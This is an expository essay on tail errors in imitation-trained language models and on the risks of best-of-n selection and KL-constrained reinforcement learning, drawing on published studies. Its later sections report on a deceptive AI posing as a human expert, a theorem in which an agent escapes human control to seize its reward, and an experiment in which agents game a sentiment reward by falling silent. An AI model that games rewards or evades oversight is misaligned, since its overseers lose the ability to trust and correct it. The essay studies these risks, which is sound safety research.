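Researchers need a demonstrator whose probabilities they know to measure an imitator's tail errors directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used a language model as the demonstrator. They trained a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model design on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. One typical sentence, about fisheries in a global financial crisis, had a probability of about one in 10¹⁸. Most of the demonstrator's output is made up of sentences that are each this rare.

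The experimenters trained imitators on a million of these sentences. Some were GPT-2 models and one was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. They then compared the probabilities that the imitators and the demonstrator gave to 500,000 new sentences from the demonstrator.

Both kinds of imitator gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The medium-sized GPT-2 did only slightly better than the small one. Some shortfall is inevitable, because the average shortfall in log probability over the demonstrator's own sentences is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect imitator. It is more informative that the imitators did not compensate by giving the common sentences too much probability, because this means the missing probability had to be somewhere else.

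LeBrun and colleagues made 30 random edits to each test sentence, one after another. Each edit swapped two tokens, deleted one, inserted one or replaced one. This produced 15 million strings, which generally became more garbled as the edits accumulated. The imitator's probabilities were about right after a few edits and too high after many. Among strings that were equally rare in the artificial language, it gave too little probability to the well-formed ones and too much to the garbled ones. It also gave too much to strings of randomly chosen tokens.

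The imitator in the editing test trained on 30 million sentences, in 60 batches of new text. Its errors on unseen sentences fell quickly at first, then leveled off for most of the distribution. Going from one million sentences to 30 million lowered the medium-sized model's loss by roughly 0.16 nats per token, so the model trained on one million had an excess loss at least 16 times the 0.01 nats in the example above. When the model trained repeatedly on the same million sentences, after about five passes it matched the true probabilities of those sentences, including the rare ones, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new ones.

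Sentence length does not fully explain the pattern. Longer sentences are rarer, and small errors accumulate with every token, but the errors grew faster with length than accumulation alone would predict. The underestimation also appeared when the experimenters started from already extensively trained GPT-2 models, and it was worse when they made the artificial language more predictable.

Most of the imitators had the same design as the demonstrator, which should make imitation easier than it is with people. But the artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the results. Because the demonstrator uses softmax, it gave even the garbled strings a nonzero probability. The experiment therefore shows that imitators overproduce some very rare outputs, not that they produce impossible ones. It also measures errors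 on individual strings, which does not reveal the total share of the imitator's output that is garbled, and best-of-n depends on that share.

*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) also finds that rare patterns are neglected, in this case by language models that generate graphs (networks of connected points). In the rarest group of patterns, the models' output missed 13% to 22% of the probability, compared with at most 0.8% among the more common patterns. Some rare patterns never appeared. These figures don't measure what the models add.

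### Imitators as smoothed distributions

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of two distributions to explain why an imitator would give extra probability to garbled text. With probability λ, which is close to 1, the next word comes from the true human distribution. Otherwise, it comes from a smoothing distribution that gives nearly the same probability to every word in the vocabulary.

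Smoothing hedges against wrongly ruling out a word. A model cannot determine exactly which words are impossible in a given context, and if it gave zero probability to a word that then appeared, its loss would be infinite. Models often train on each text only once, so they constantly encounter new text, and giving every word a little probability keeps their loss finite.

In older language models, the smoothing is explicit. A 5-gram model counts how often each word follows each four-word phrase in its training text. Most of these counts are zero, so engineers add a little probability to every word. Hewitt and colleagues show that text generated by such a model is locally coherent until the program draws a word that never followed the preceding phrase. The next four-word phrase is then new as well, so the model draws the next word from the smoothing distribution alone. In their example, a passage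 about a medical disorder suddenly turns into a string of unrelated words.

Each probability can be tiny even when the total is substantial. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each non-human word has a probability of about four in a million, but together they could account for nearly 20%. Aboulalaâ uses 3% as an illustrative total for the unlikely tokens at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is then nearly 100%. This figure may overstate the problem, since some unlikely tokens are good but unusual words.

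A smoothed imitator also comes close to the ceiling derived above, because it keeps human outputs in roughly the right proportions and adds errors. If it gives 3% of the probability at each step to words no human would write there, the excess loss is about 0.03 nats per token, or 15 nats over 500 tokens, and nearly every 500-token output contains an error.

Smoothing alone would not make an imitator dangerous. It spreads probability so thinly that a particular sequence of 20 non-human words would have a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁸, far too low for it to appear in any feasible number of samples. Any non-human text that did appear would mostly be garbled, and a sensible scorer would rank it low. Selection could produce a coherent plan that no human would devise only if the imitator's errors were concentrated on coherent text.

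There is reason to think that some of an imitator's errors are fluent. Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture an idealization, and they note that neural networks generalize, for example by learning that "home" can appear where "house" did. Errors from this kind of generalization would be fluent, like the invented holiday and the plausible falsehoods that Kalai and colleagues expect from well-trained base models. The smoothing account explains why text sometimes breaks down, but it doesn't reliably predict how often an imitator makes fluent mistakes.

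### Whether larger models make fewer errors

If unlikely words derail an imitator, its text should become more random as it gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* using base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and had it write up to 1,024 tokens.

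They then compared each model's average log loss on the human continuations with its entropy, which is its average log loss on its own samples. For a perfect imitator, the two are equal. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text was higher and kept rising.

For prose, larger models were only slightly better. The gap between entropy and loss hardly changed with size in the older model families, Llama 2 and Pythia. In the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was roughly proportional to size raised to the power −0.13. The gap shrank faster for code, with exponents of about −0.2 for the older families and −0.35 for the newer ones. Cao and colleagues calculate that cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.10, and about a thousand times as much with an exponent of −0.33.

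One explanation for the difference comes from analyzing a simple generator that derails whenever it produces a word it saw only once in training. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. More data repeats the old rare words but also introduces new ones, so the total probability of words seen only once hardly falls. In code, frequencies fall more steeply, roughly as rank to the power −1.5, and the probability of derailing is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data. These predictions roughly match the measured exponents, although three datasets are too few to establish the link.

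The gap is also an indirect measure, because it shows that the models' text drifts from human text but not how many of their outputs no human would write. The newer families improved somewhat faster, which Cao and colleagues tentatively attribute to a late stage of training on better and less varied text.

Chatbots can write long, coherent answers despite this problem. In the same experiments, training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy but raised their loss on human text. Such training can make text more coherent without matching the variety of human writing more closely, so a chatbot's fluency is weak evidence that its base model imitates people accurately.

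### Sequences that cannot occur in the training data

Researchers know for certain that some token sequences are outside the support, because a program called a tokenizer splits every training text into tokens in one fixed way. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, treats "the" as a single token, so the word never appears in the training data, however large, as "t" followed by "he". A perfect imitator would never produce that split, but softmax gives it a positive probability.

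Vieira and colleagues estimated how much a model's loss would fall if it could no longer produce such impossible splits. The probability the model gave to these splits can be calculated from that drop, using the same equality used to derive the ceiling. For Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, the drop was 0.8 to 1.5 bits per text, where a bit is 0.69 nats. This implies that between 43% and 65% of the texts these models generate contain at least one impossible split. Yet the splits account for less than 1% of the models' total loss, which was between about 160 and 290 bits per text. The share of generated texts with an impossible split was about 65% for the smallest model, 45% for the middle one and 62% for the largest, so it did not fall steadily with size.

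Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that an earlier study found the total probability of impossible splits to be negligible, while later work found the opposite. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) states that models mostly produce the standard splits and usually have a small probability of departing from them at each step. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between single steps and whole texts. A drop of 1.4 bits over 250 tokens is only about 0.4% per token, but it affects 62% of the texts.

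These errors are usually harmless, because the tokens still join into ordinary text. The friend reading the thank-you notes could not see an unusual split, so she would not favor notes that contain one. An invented holiday may be much rarer in the imitator's output, but the friend can see it and likes it best.

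## Training data that does not all come from the intended people

An imitator that fitted its training data perfectly would make none of these errors, but it would still copy everything in the data, including anything the intended people didn't produce. Suppose the training data are scans of the woman's notes, taken from a box in her attic. A few of the scans are blank sheets that slipped into the machine, and a few are notes by a neighbor who wrote greeting cards for a living. A perfect imitator would produce blank sheets and the neighbor's notes exactly as often as they appear in the scans.

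*Conditioning Predictive Models* compares a language model's training data to the view through a camera. The camera is the whole process by which people write things and post them online, and other people collect and filter the results. The model learns to predict whatever the camera shows, so in that sense its demonstrator is this whole process, even if the developers intended it to learn from particular people.

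The training loss does not reveal this problem, because the text that developers set aside for testing comes from the same box. If one item in 10,000 is foreign, the KL divergence D(woman ‖ imitator) is only 0.0001 nats. Best-of-n can return foreign items at most n times as often as they occur in the box, and the actual increase depends on the scorer. Scoring by the imitator's own probability favors the blank sheets, while scoring by writing quality may favor the neighbor's text.

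### Why the most probable output can be a blank page

Ranking samples by the imitator's own probability needs no outside judge, but it can favor an output unlike what the demonstrators usually produce. This is because it ranks individual outputs, and people rarely write the same thing twice. Each of the woman's notes might have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ or less, because she could have worded it in so many other ways. If one scan in 10,000 is blank, the blank sheet is by far the most probable note, even though nearly all her notes have words.

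Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out how little noise this takes. Suppose there are N good outputs, all equally likely, and M bad ones, also equally likely, and that bad outputs make up a share ε of the training data. Each bad output then has probability ε/M and each good one has (1 − ε)/N, so the bad ones rank first whenever

ε > M/(N + M).

If a short sentence has 20 acceptable translations and ten possible bad outputs, bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the training data for one of them to become the most probable output. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts, and with ten bad ones, a share of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one abstract in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model must rank a bad one first, although a person sampling from it would see a bad one only about once in a trillion draws. Better training would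 not help, because the model's probabilities are already correct.

When the noise is highly varied, selection has the opposite effect and makes the output cleaner than the data. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a set of equally likely 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But any particular misspelled version of a story is less likely than the correct version, so the most probable outputs have no mistakes. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 samples, according to the imitator's own probabilities, would usually give a story with two mistakes or fewer.

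Both kinds of noise can get past developers' filters for web text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset, for pages from programs that trap web crawlers in mazes of automatically generated nonsense. It found one. The page included the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Such varied nonsense is unlikely to contain any model's most probable output, so the noise that matters for this scorer is the repetitive kind, such as blank responses or copies of the input.

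### Searching for the most probable output

There are more possible 20-word translations of a sentence than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, still found the single most probable output of an English-to-German translation network for each of 2,169 sentences. Adding a word can only lower a text's probability, so their program could abandon an unfinished translation as soon as it became less probable than the best finished one so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was empty.

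Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the most probable partial versions, perhaps ten, at each step. Exact search always finds the most probable translation. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. Beam search did better because it failed to find the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. The most probable translations were worst for inputs above 40 tokens, where they were nearly always empty. A larger and better model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences.

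Yoshida and colleagues repeated the search with other models, including a Chinese-to-English translation model, a version of GPT-2 that wrote endings for short stories, and LLaMA-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. The translation model's most probable output was empty for 57.7% of inputs. LLaMA-7B's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, such as questions and writing tasks. The rates were lower for Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions.

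Some of the other top-ranked outputs were also useless. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output", which looks like a leftover from a dataset. Guanaco's most probable response was often a piece of the instruction, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the instruction. When LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a single fact. This fits the argument about noise, because a factual question has few good answers, so each can be quite probable.

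Another result supports the same explanation. Empty translations were less probable for longer Chinese sentences, yet they ranked first more often. Longer sentences had so many more good translations that the probability of each one fell even further. Yoshida and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding untranslated copies of sentences to the training data made searches fail more often.

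However, noise in the data can't be the whole explanation. The story endings came from a much cleaner dataset, and the model still gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, which Yoshida and colleagues regard as a model error. Alpaca and Guanaco were also trained only on complete responses. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, mainly blame the log loss itself for the repetitive text that such searches produce. The calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ abstracts proves that a perfect fit would not prevent the problem, but it does not show how much of the problem in existing models comes from their data.

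### Why random draws rarely find it

Exact search considers every output the imitator could produce, whereas best-of-n chooses only from the samples it has drawn. Even the most probable output may be very unlikely to be drawn. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the most probable word at each step has a probability of 0.45, so the chance of drawing the most probable word 100 times in a row is about 2 in 10³⁵.

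Empty outputs are much more common than that, but most sets of samples still won't include one:

| Model | Inputs for which an empty output ranks first | Probability of an empty output for a typical input | Chance that 100 draws include one | Chance that 10,000 draws include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,200 | 4% | 99% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 | 1.1% | 67% |
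| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 | 0.2% | 16% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |

Exact search would return an empty response to about 700 of the 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, while best-of-100 with the same scorer would do so roughly 1% of the time. The exact-search results are therefore good evidence of what a model ranks first, but poor evidence of what best-of-n returns at ordinary sample sizes. If a flaw occurs in one output in a trillion, like the one in the abstracts, only about one in a million sets of a million samples would contain it.

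Best-of-n with this scorer does have a more ordinary bias toward short texts. If each word has a log-probability of about −3 nats, a ten-word note has a probability of around e⁻³⁰ and a fifty-word note around e⁻¹⁵⁰. Ranking notes by probability is then almost the same as ranking them by length, so best-of-n tends to pick the shortest note instead of the warmest one, which the friend would carefully choose.

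### Fixing the length

Stahlberg and Byrne first tried to solve the problem by requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original. This ruled out empty translations, but many of the new top-ranked translations were only slightly longer than the minimum. They then required each translation to be exactly as long as the human one. With this rule, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search, on the roughly half of the sentences they could test.

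Yoshida and colleagues ran a similar test with lengths of up to 12 tokens and published many of the results. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. When they fixed the length at 12 tokens, the most probable output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. Apart from the empty translation, the model's ranking was sound. Almost all the outputs were fluent and relevant once the length was sufficient, and the story model gave similar results.

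Length alone was not enough for LLaMA-7B, which also ranked repeated instructions highly. So Yoshida and colleagues used a reward model to label some of LLaMA-7B's outputs as good or bad, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to guide a beam search. Human raters preferred the guided output 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, with the rest tied.

These remedies work because a blank page or a repeated instruction is easy to recognize. A well-written text by the wrong author is much harder to detect, and a scorer that rewards good writing is unlikely to reject it.

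### Authors who pass a higher bar

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn worries about this second kind of foreign text, because strong selection might return the work of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. He suggests prompting a model with a description of a good and extremely capable person who is about to explain how to do a task, but even a single sample might come from someone who believes they are good but isn't.

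*Conditioning Predictive Models* uses chess to illustrate how a higher standard can change the likely author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Asking for a strong enough game therefore has the same effect as asking for a computer's game. Hubinger and his coauthors expect the same to happen in other fields as AI systems improve and more of their work is published.

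They also asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue an essay on the future of AI, and it ended the essay with a line crediting "an AI writer". This is weak evidence that the model was predicting AI text, because its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

Their argument about prompts also applies to selection, because drawing samples until one passes a test gives the same distribution as the imitator's output given that it passes. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, compares a model continuing a prompt to a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a human would write that prompt. Since q is then tiny, he considers the guarantee very weak. But a long prompt about pruning roses is also extremely improbable, and nothing about its likely author is suspicious. The risk depends on how much more often other authors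 would write such a text than the intended people would.

### A worked example

Suppose non-human authors wrote one in 10,000 of the training texts, and the imitator reproduces all its authors perfectly. A scorer that accepts only exceptional work passes 10% of the non-human texts and one in a million of the human texts.

Out of every billion samples, 100,000 are non-human, and 10,000 of those pass. The rest are human, and about 1,000 of them pass. So about 91% of the passing samples are non-human, even though 99.99% of all samples are human. About 11 samples in a million pass, so finding one takes about 90,000 draws on average.

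The next table shows what best-of-n returns if passing texts outrank all others, the scorer has no preference among them, and it also has no preference among texts that fail:

| Samples | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the selected text is non-human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 91% |

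Choosing the best of n samples can make a text at most n times as likely. With 1,000 samples, non-human texts become about 100 times as likely, which is well within that limit. But the limit is relative to the whole mixture of authors, and by 100,000 samples the selected text is more likely to come from the non-human minority than from a person.

The result depends mainly on how much the two pass rates differ. If both groups passed equally often, one passing text in 10,000 would be non-human, however high the bar. If non-human authors kept their 10% pass rate while only one human text in 100,000 passed, half of the passing texts would be non-human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* states a general version of this rule for an AI that could produce any result a user asked for. Once the requested result is less probable than the existence of such an AI, a matching text most likely came from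 the AI.

The same book-length paper argues that even if the training data contain no text by a dangerous AI, a good predictor should give some probability to such an author, much as a person can imagine one. That probability rises when the requested work would be very hard for humans. The worry then also covers authors the model can only guess at, which makes it harder to test. It also makes the 10% pass rate less certain, because an imitator may give some probability to a brilliant author without being able to write anything brilliant. Its attempts would then fail the test like everyone else's. Hubinger and his coauthors reply that even a poor guess at what a malicious AI would write could be dangerous. That is most plausible when the scorer is a person whom a clever text could mislead.

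They also consider how the risk grows with repeated use. If each sample independently has probability p of coming from a deceptive author, a user should expect to draw a deceptive sample after about 1/p samples. But the samples may not be independent. A user might be unsure whether deceptive AIs are a likely source of a certain kind of text, even though the model's probabilities already settle the question. Then either all the samples are deceptive or none are, and drawing more adds no risk.

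### How much AI text there is

The figure of one text in 10,000 is now far too low for the open web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. They corrected for the detectors' known errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025, the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year.

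| Kind of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least widely linked sites | 27.5% |

These figures are shares of web pages, and the share in a training dataset can be higher or lower. Developers may include older crawls, which contain less AI text, or give more weight to universities and other well-connected sites. The figures also count pages that a person wrote and an AI only revised.

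Some practices increase the share of AI-written text in training data. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a quality filter that helped choose the training data for OLMo 2, an open language model. The filter's developers trained it to tell good text from general web text, using examples of good text that included machine-written instructions. Such a filter could favor AI text before any imitator exists, although *Gaperon* examines its effect on leaked test questions, not on AI text. Other developers add AI text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies using language models to rewrite web pages as training material, and one of its configurations produced more than ten million documents.

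If 24% of an imitator's samples were in the style of AI authors and these passed the scorer's test twice as often as human-style samples, 39% of the passing texts would be AI-style. If they passed half as often, 14% would be. Much of the AI text on the web may be routine copy that a demanding scorer would reject, so selecting for quality could favor humans in some fields and AIs in others. The prevalence figures are strong evidence that web data no longer comes only from people, but they also count ordinary chatbot output, so they don't show how much of the data comes from the deceptive authors Jermyn fears.

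### Keeping other authors out

One commenter on Jermyn's post argued that unsafe training data is the greater danger. If so, the worked example is mainly an argument for better data. Another commenter pointed out that some datasets record how well each person did, such as recordings of people playing the video game Breakout with their scores. A model trained on these can be asked for a score in the top 5% of human scores, rather than one nobody has reached. Ordinary web text has no such scores. The same commenter also suggested training a model on its own outputs, so that its imitation of a fairly good biologist gradually improves and users never have to request an exceptional one. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly but did not find it very comforting, because small improvements could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI.

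The most direct remedy is to remove AI text from the data. In the worked example, removing 90% of the non-human texts would lower their share of passing texts from 91% to 50%, and removing 99% would lower it to 9%. So even a good filter might leave a large share of non-human texts among those that pass. Detectors also vary in quality. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an imitator might learn never to produce AI text if its data contained none, but that any AI text left in the data would contradict this rule. Even if all AI text were removed, a powerful AI could still influence what people write.

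Training only on text from before 2022 would exclude most AI authors, but it would also lose everything written since. It would not remove blank pages or untrustworthy people. If a model has trained on newer text too, asking it for something from an earlier period is less reliable, because an invented past may conflict with events in the model's data, and the model might continue the request as fiction.

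Developers can also select less strictly. Suppose one human text in 1,000 passes, and non-human authors still produce one text in 10,000. Even if every non-human text passed, they would make up only 9% of the passing texts. Hubinger and his coauthors recommend making increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the results no longer improve, because a request beyond the model's ability makes it more likely to imitate a non-human author without producing better work.

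## Unfamiliar situations and simple non-human behavior

Even if an imitator's training data came only from the intended people, the data would not determine what those people would do in situations they had never faced. Suppose all the woman's notes went to relatives and friends, and then a company sends her a free kettle. The imitator now has to write to a company for the first time.

Her past notes fit two rules. Under the first, she would write much as she always does. Under the second, she writes warmly to people but sends companies a blank card. Both rules give every note in the attic the same probability, so the notes are not evidence for one over the other. A careful imitator would favor the first because it is simpler, but it would not exclude the second. It would therefore give the blank card a small probability, which selection could raise.

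Cohen and colleagues argue that an optimizer can exploit this leftover probability. They study agents that learn by reinforcement learning under a limit on their KL divergence from an imitator. A careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because its data are too limited to rule them out, and simple behavior should be especially hard for it to rule out. Earning nearly the maximum reward counts as simple because "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short description, even if doing it takes great skill. An agent can therefore adopt a reward-seeking pattern that the imitator has not ruled out, with only a small increase in divergence.

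### The theorem

The theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method assigns a weight to every program that might be generating the data. A program of b bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. Weight then shifts from programs that predict the data badly to those that predict it well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. No computer can do this exactly, but it is a standard mathematical model of careful and open-minded reasoning.

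The complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes it. An event is unprecedented if it has never happened in the agent's history. Writing to a company for the first time is a simple unprecedented event, because a short program could recognize it.

Let ξ be the imitator, U the utility function that the agent maximizes, h the history so far, and E an unprecedented event that has just occurred. Theorem 1 states that for any target v below the best achievable expected utility, some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

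KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2.

This divergence adds up over all the agent's later actions and takes the worst case over what the agent might observe. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If U is the sum of rewards, K(U) is small too. The formula includes the last term because the search's stopping condition uses the number v·ξ(h), which one can make simpler by adjusting v. The formula doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behave or how long the agent keeps acting.

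Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments, not the theorem, to conclude that the policy π is harmful. According to these arguments, a reward function usually differs from what its designers want, and nearly maximal reward is then a bad sign. In the case that worries Cohen and colleagues most, the agent is clever enough to see that it can secure such reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. A reader who rejects this reasoning can accept the theorem and still think the policy harmless.

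### How the proof works

Any program that imitates the woman can be modified to check whether E has happened. Until E happens, the modified program runs the original. Afterward, it searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds v and follows that policy instead.

Let Δ be the sum in the square brackets. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Before E, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights. Every program has a modified partner like this. When E occurs, the partners together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, and they all switch to the same reward-seeking policy π. For every possible sequence of later actions, therefore,

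ξ(actions) > 2^(−Δ) × π(actions).

The log density ratio never exceeds Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, so the KL divergence cannot exceed that either. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where it could multiply, which gives a looser limit of 1.44Δ nats.)

The agent can start by copying the imitator exactly, which uses none of its divergence budget. When a simple unprecedented event occurs, it can use the whole budget to switch to seeking reward.

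The inequality holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average, so it also applies to sampling. A complete run of the imitator follows the reward-seeking policy with probability at least 2^(−Δ). If Δ were 20 bits, this probability would be at least 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, and best-of-n with 2^20 runs would have at least a 63% chance of including such a run.

But Δ is probably much larger than 20 bits, because it includes the code for the search. Even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or 555 nats. A reinforcement learning agent allowed 0.001 nats per token would reach that total after 555,000 tokens, whereas best-of-n would need around 10²⁴¹ samples. The theorem is therefore a much more serious warning about long-running reinforcement learning than about best-of-n. When selecting among samples, the greater risk is behavior that takes only a few bits to describe, such as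 sending a blank card.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of data on human behavior does not appear in the formula. A longer record can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one is more complex and K(E) is larger. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event of your last month with the simplest new event of your second month of life.

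Their Proposition 2 shows that, as time passes, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls behind even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. However long the agent has been running, there is always a later time step whose number has a very short description.

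That step may be very far ahead, though. An agent that has taken a billion steps must wait nine times its lifetime so far to reach step ten billion, and the proposition sets no limit on the wait. An agent that cannot wait can use the current step number, T, which takes at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits to specify. That is about 40 bits after a billion steps and 50 after a trillion, so a thousandfold increase in steps raises this upper bound by only about 11 bits, or 7.5 nats.

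An increase of 7.5 nats makes little difference to an agent allowed hundreds of nats, but it substantially protects best-of-n, where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. The minimum probability that the proof guarantees for the switch falls by a factor of about 1,800, so finding the switch could take 1,800 times as many samples. More data may therefore protect selection much better than it protects reinforcement learning, though the imitator's actual probability of switching could be higher than the guaranteed minimum.

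Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since their developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also consider whether KL divergence is at fault and find that a common alternative, total variation distance, is worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Even with a perfect imitator, an agent that may differ from its demonstrator by 1% on this measure can move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward actions, including ones the demonstrator never takes. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that the agent cannot do anything that is impossible for the imitator.

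### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play the teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. A small sentiment model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

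Developers usually subtract a penalty for each token's divergence. The experimenters found that this penalty either became too weak to matter once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy or was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They instead gave each agent a fixed budget for the whole conversation and deducted the log density ratio of every token it wrote. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20 nats, raising the budgets gradually over the first three million training steps. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimized because it earned much less reward than the others.

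The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a reward of 0.5 because the sentiment model treats an empty reply as neutral. The first silences used much of the budget, but later ones used very little, because after several empty turns Mixtral itself predicts more of them. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which drew on the budget only once. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they used almost all of it to make silence more likely and had moderate success.

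The pattern resembles the proof, in which the policy uses divergence once to switch to a simple behavior and then needs little more to continue it. Doubling the conversation length to 512 tokens, with the same total budget, halved the average divergence available per token. Silence stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although it should have become less frequent if the average measured how human-like the teacher was. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

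They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points, so the direction of the result is clear. However, the only judge was a language model that rated quality and complexity, and nobody asked people whether the teacher seemed human.

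The experiment does not test the part of the argument that makes the theorem alarming, which is that the harmful policy is simple because maximizing reward is a short instruction. In the conversations, silence was probably the best way to earn reward, but it would have been a simple behavior under any reward function. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are good evidence that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that an imitator rarely shows, but they do not show that Mixtral gives appreciable probability to skilled reward seeking.

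### Would people fall silent?

The dispute is about how far the agents moved from people, but the budgets limit how far they moved from Mixtral. To connect the two, Cohen and colleagues point out that if an agent always does something that people do in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, its divergence from people must exceed 10 nats (e¹⁰ is about 22,000). They find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training.

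This figure is an estimate rather than a count. It is convincing for real classrooms but less so for web text, which mixes conversations with damaged transcripts and blank templates. LLaMA-7B gave an empty response to a typical instruction about once in 9,000 samples, perhaps partly because its training data contained blank responses. If the same is true of Mixtral, the silent teacher is partly an accurate imitation of bad data.

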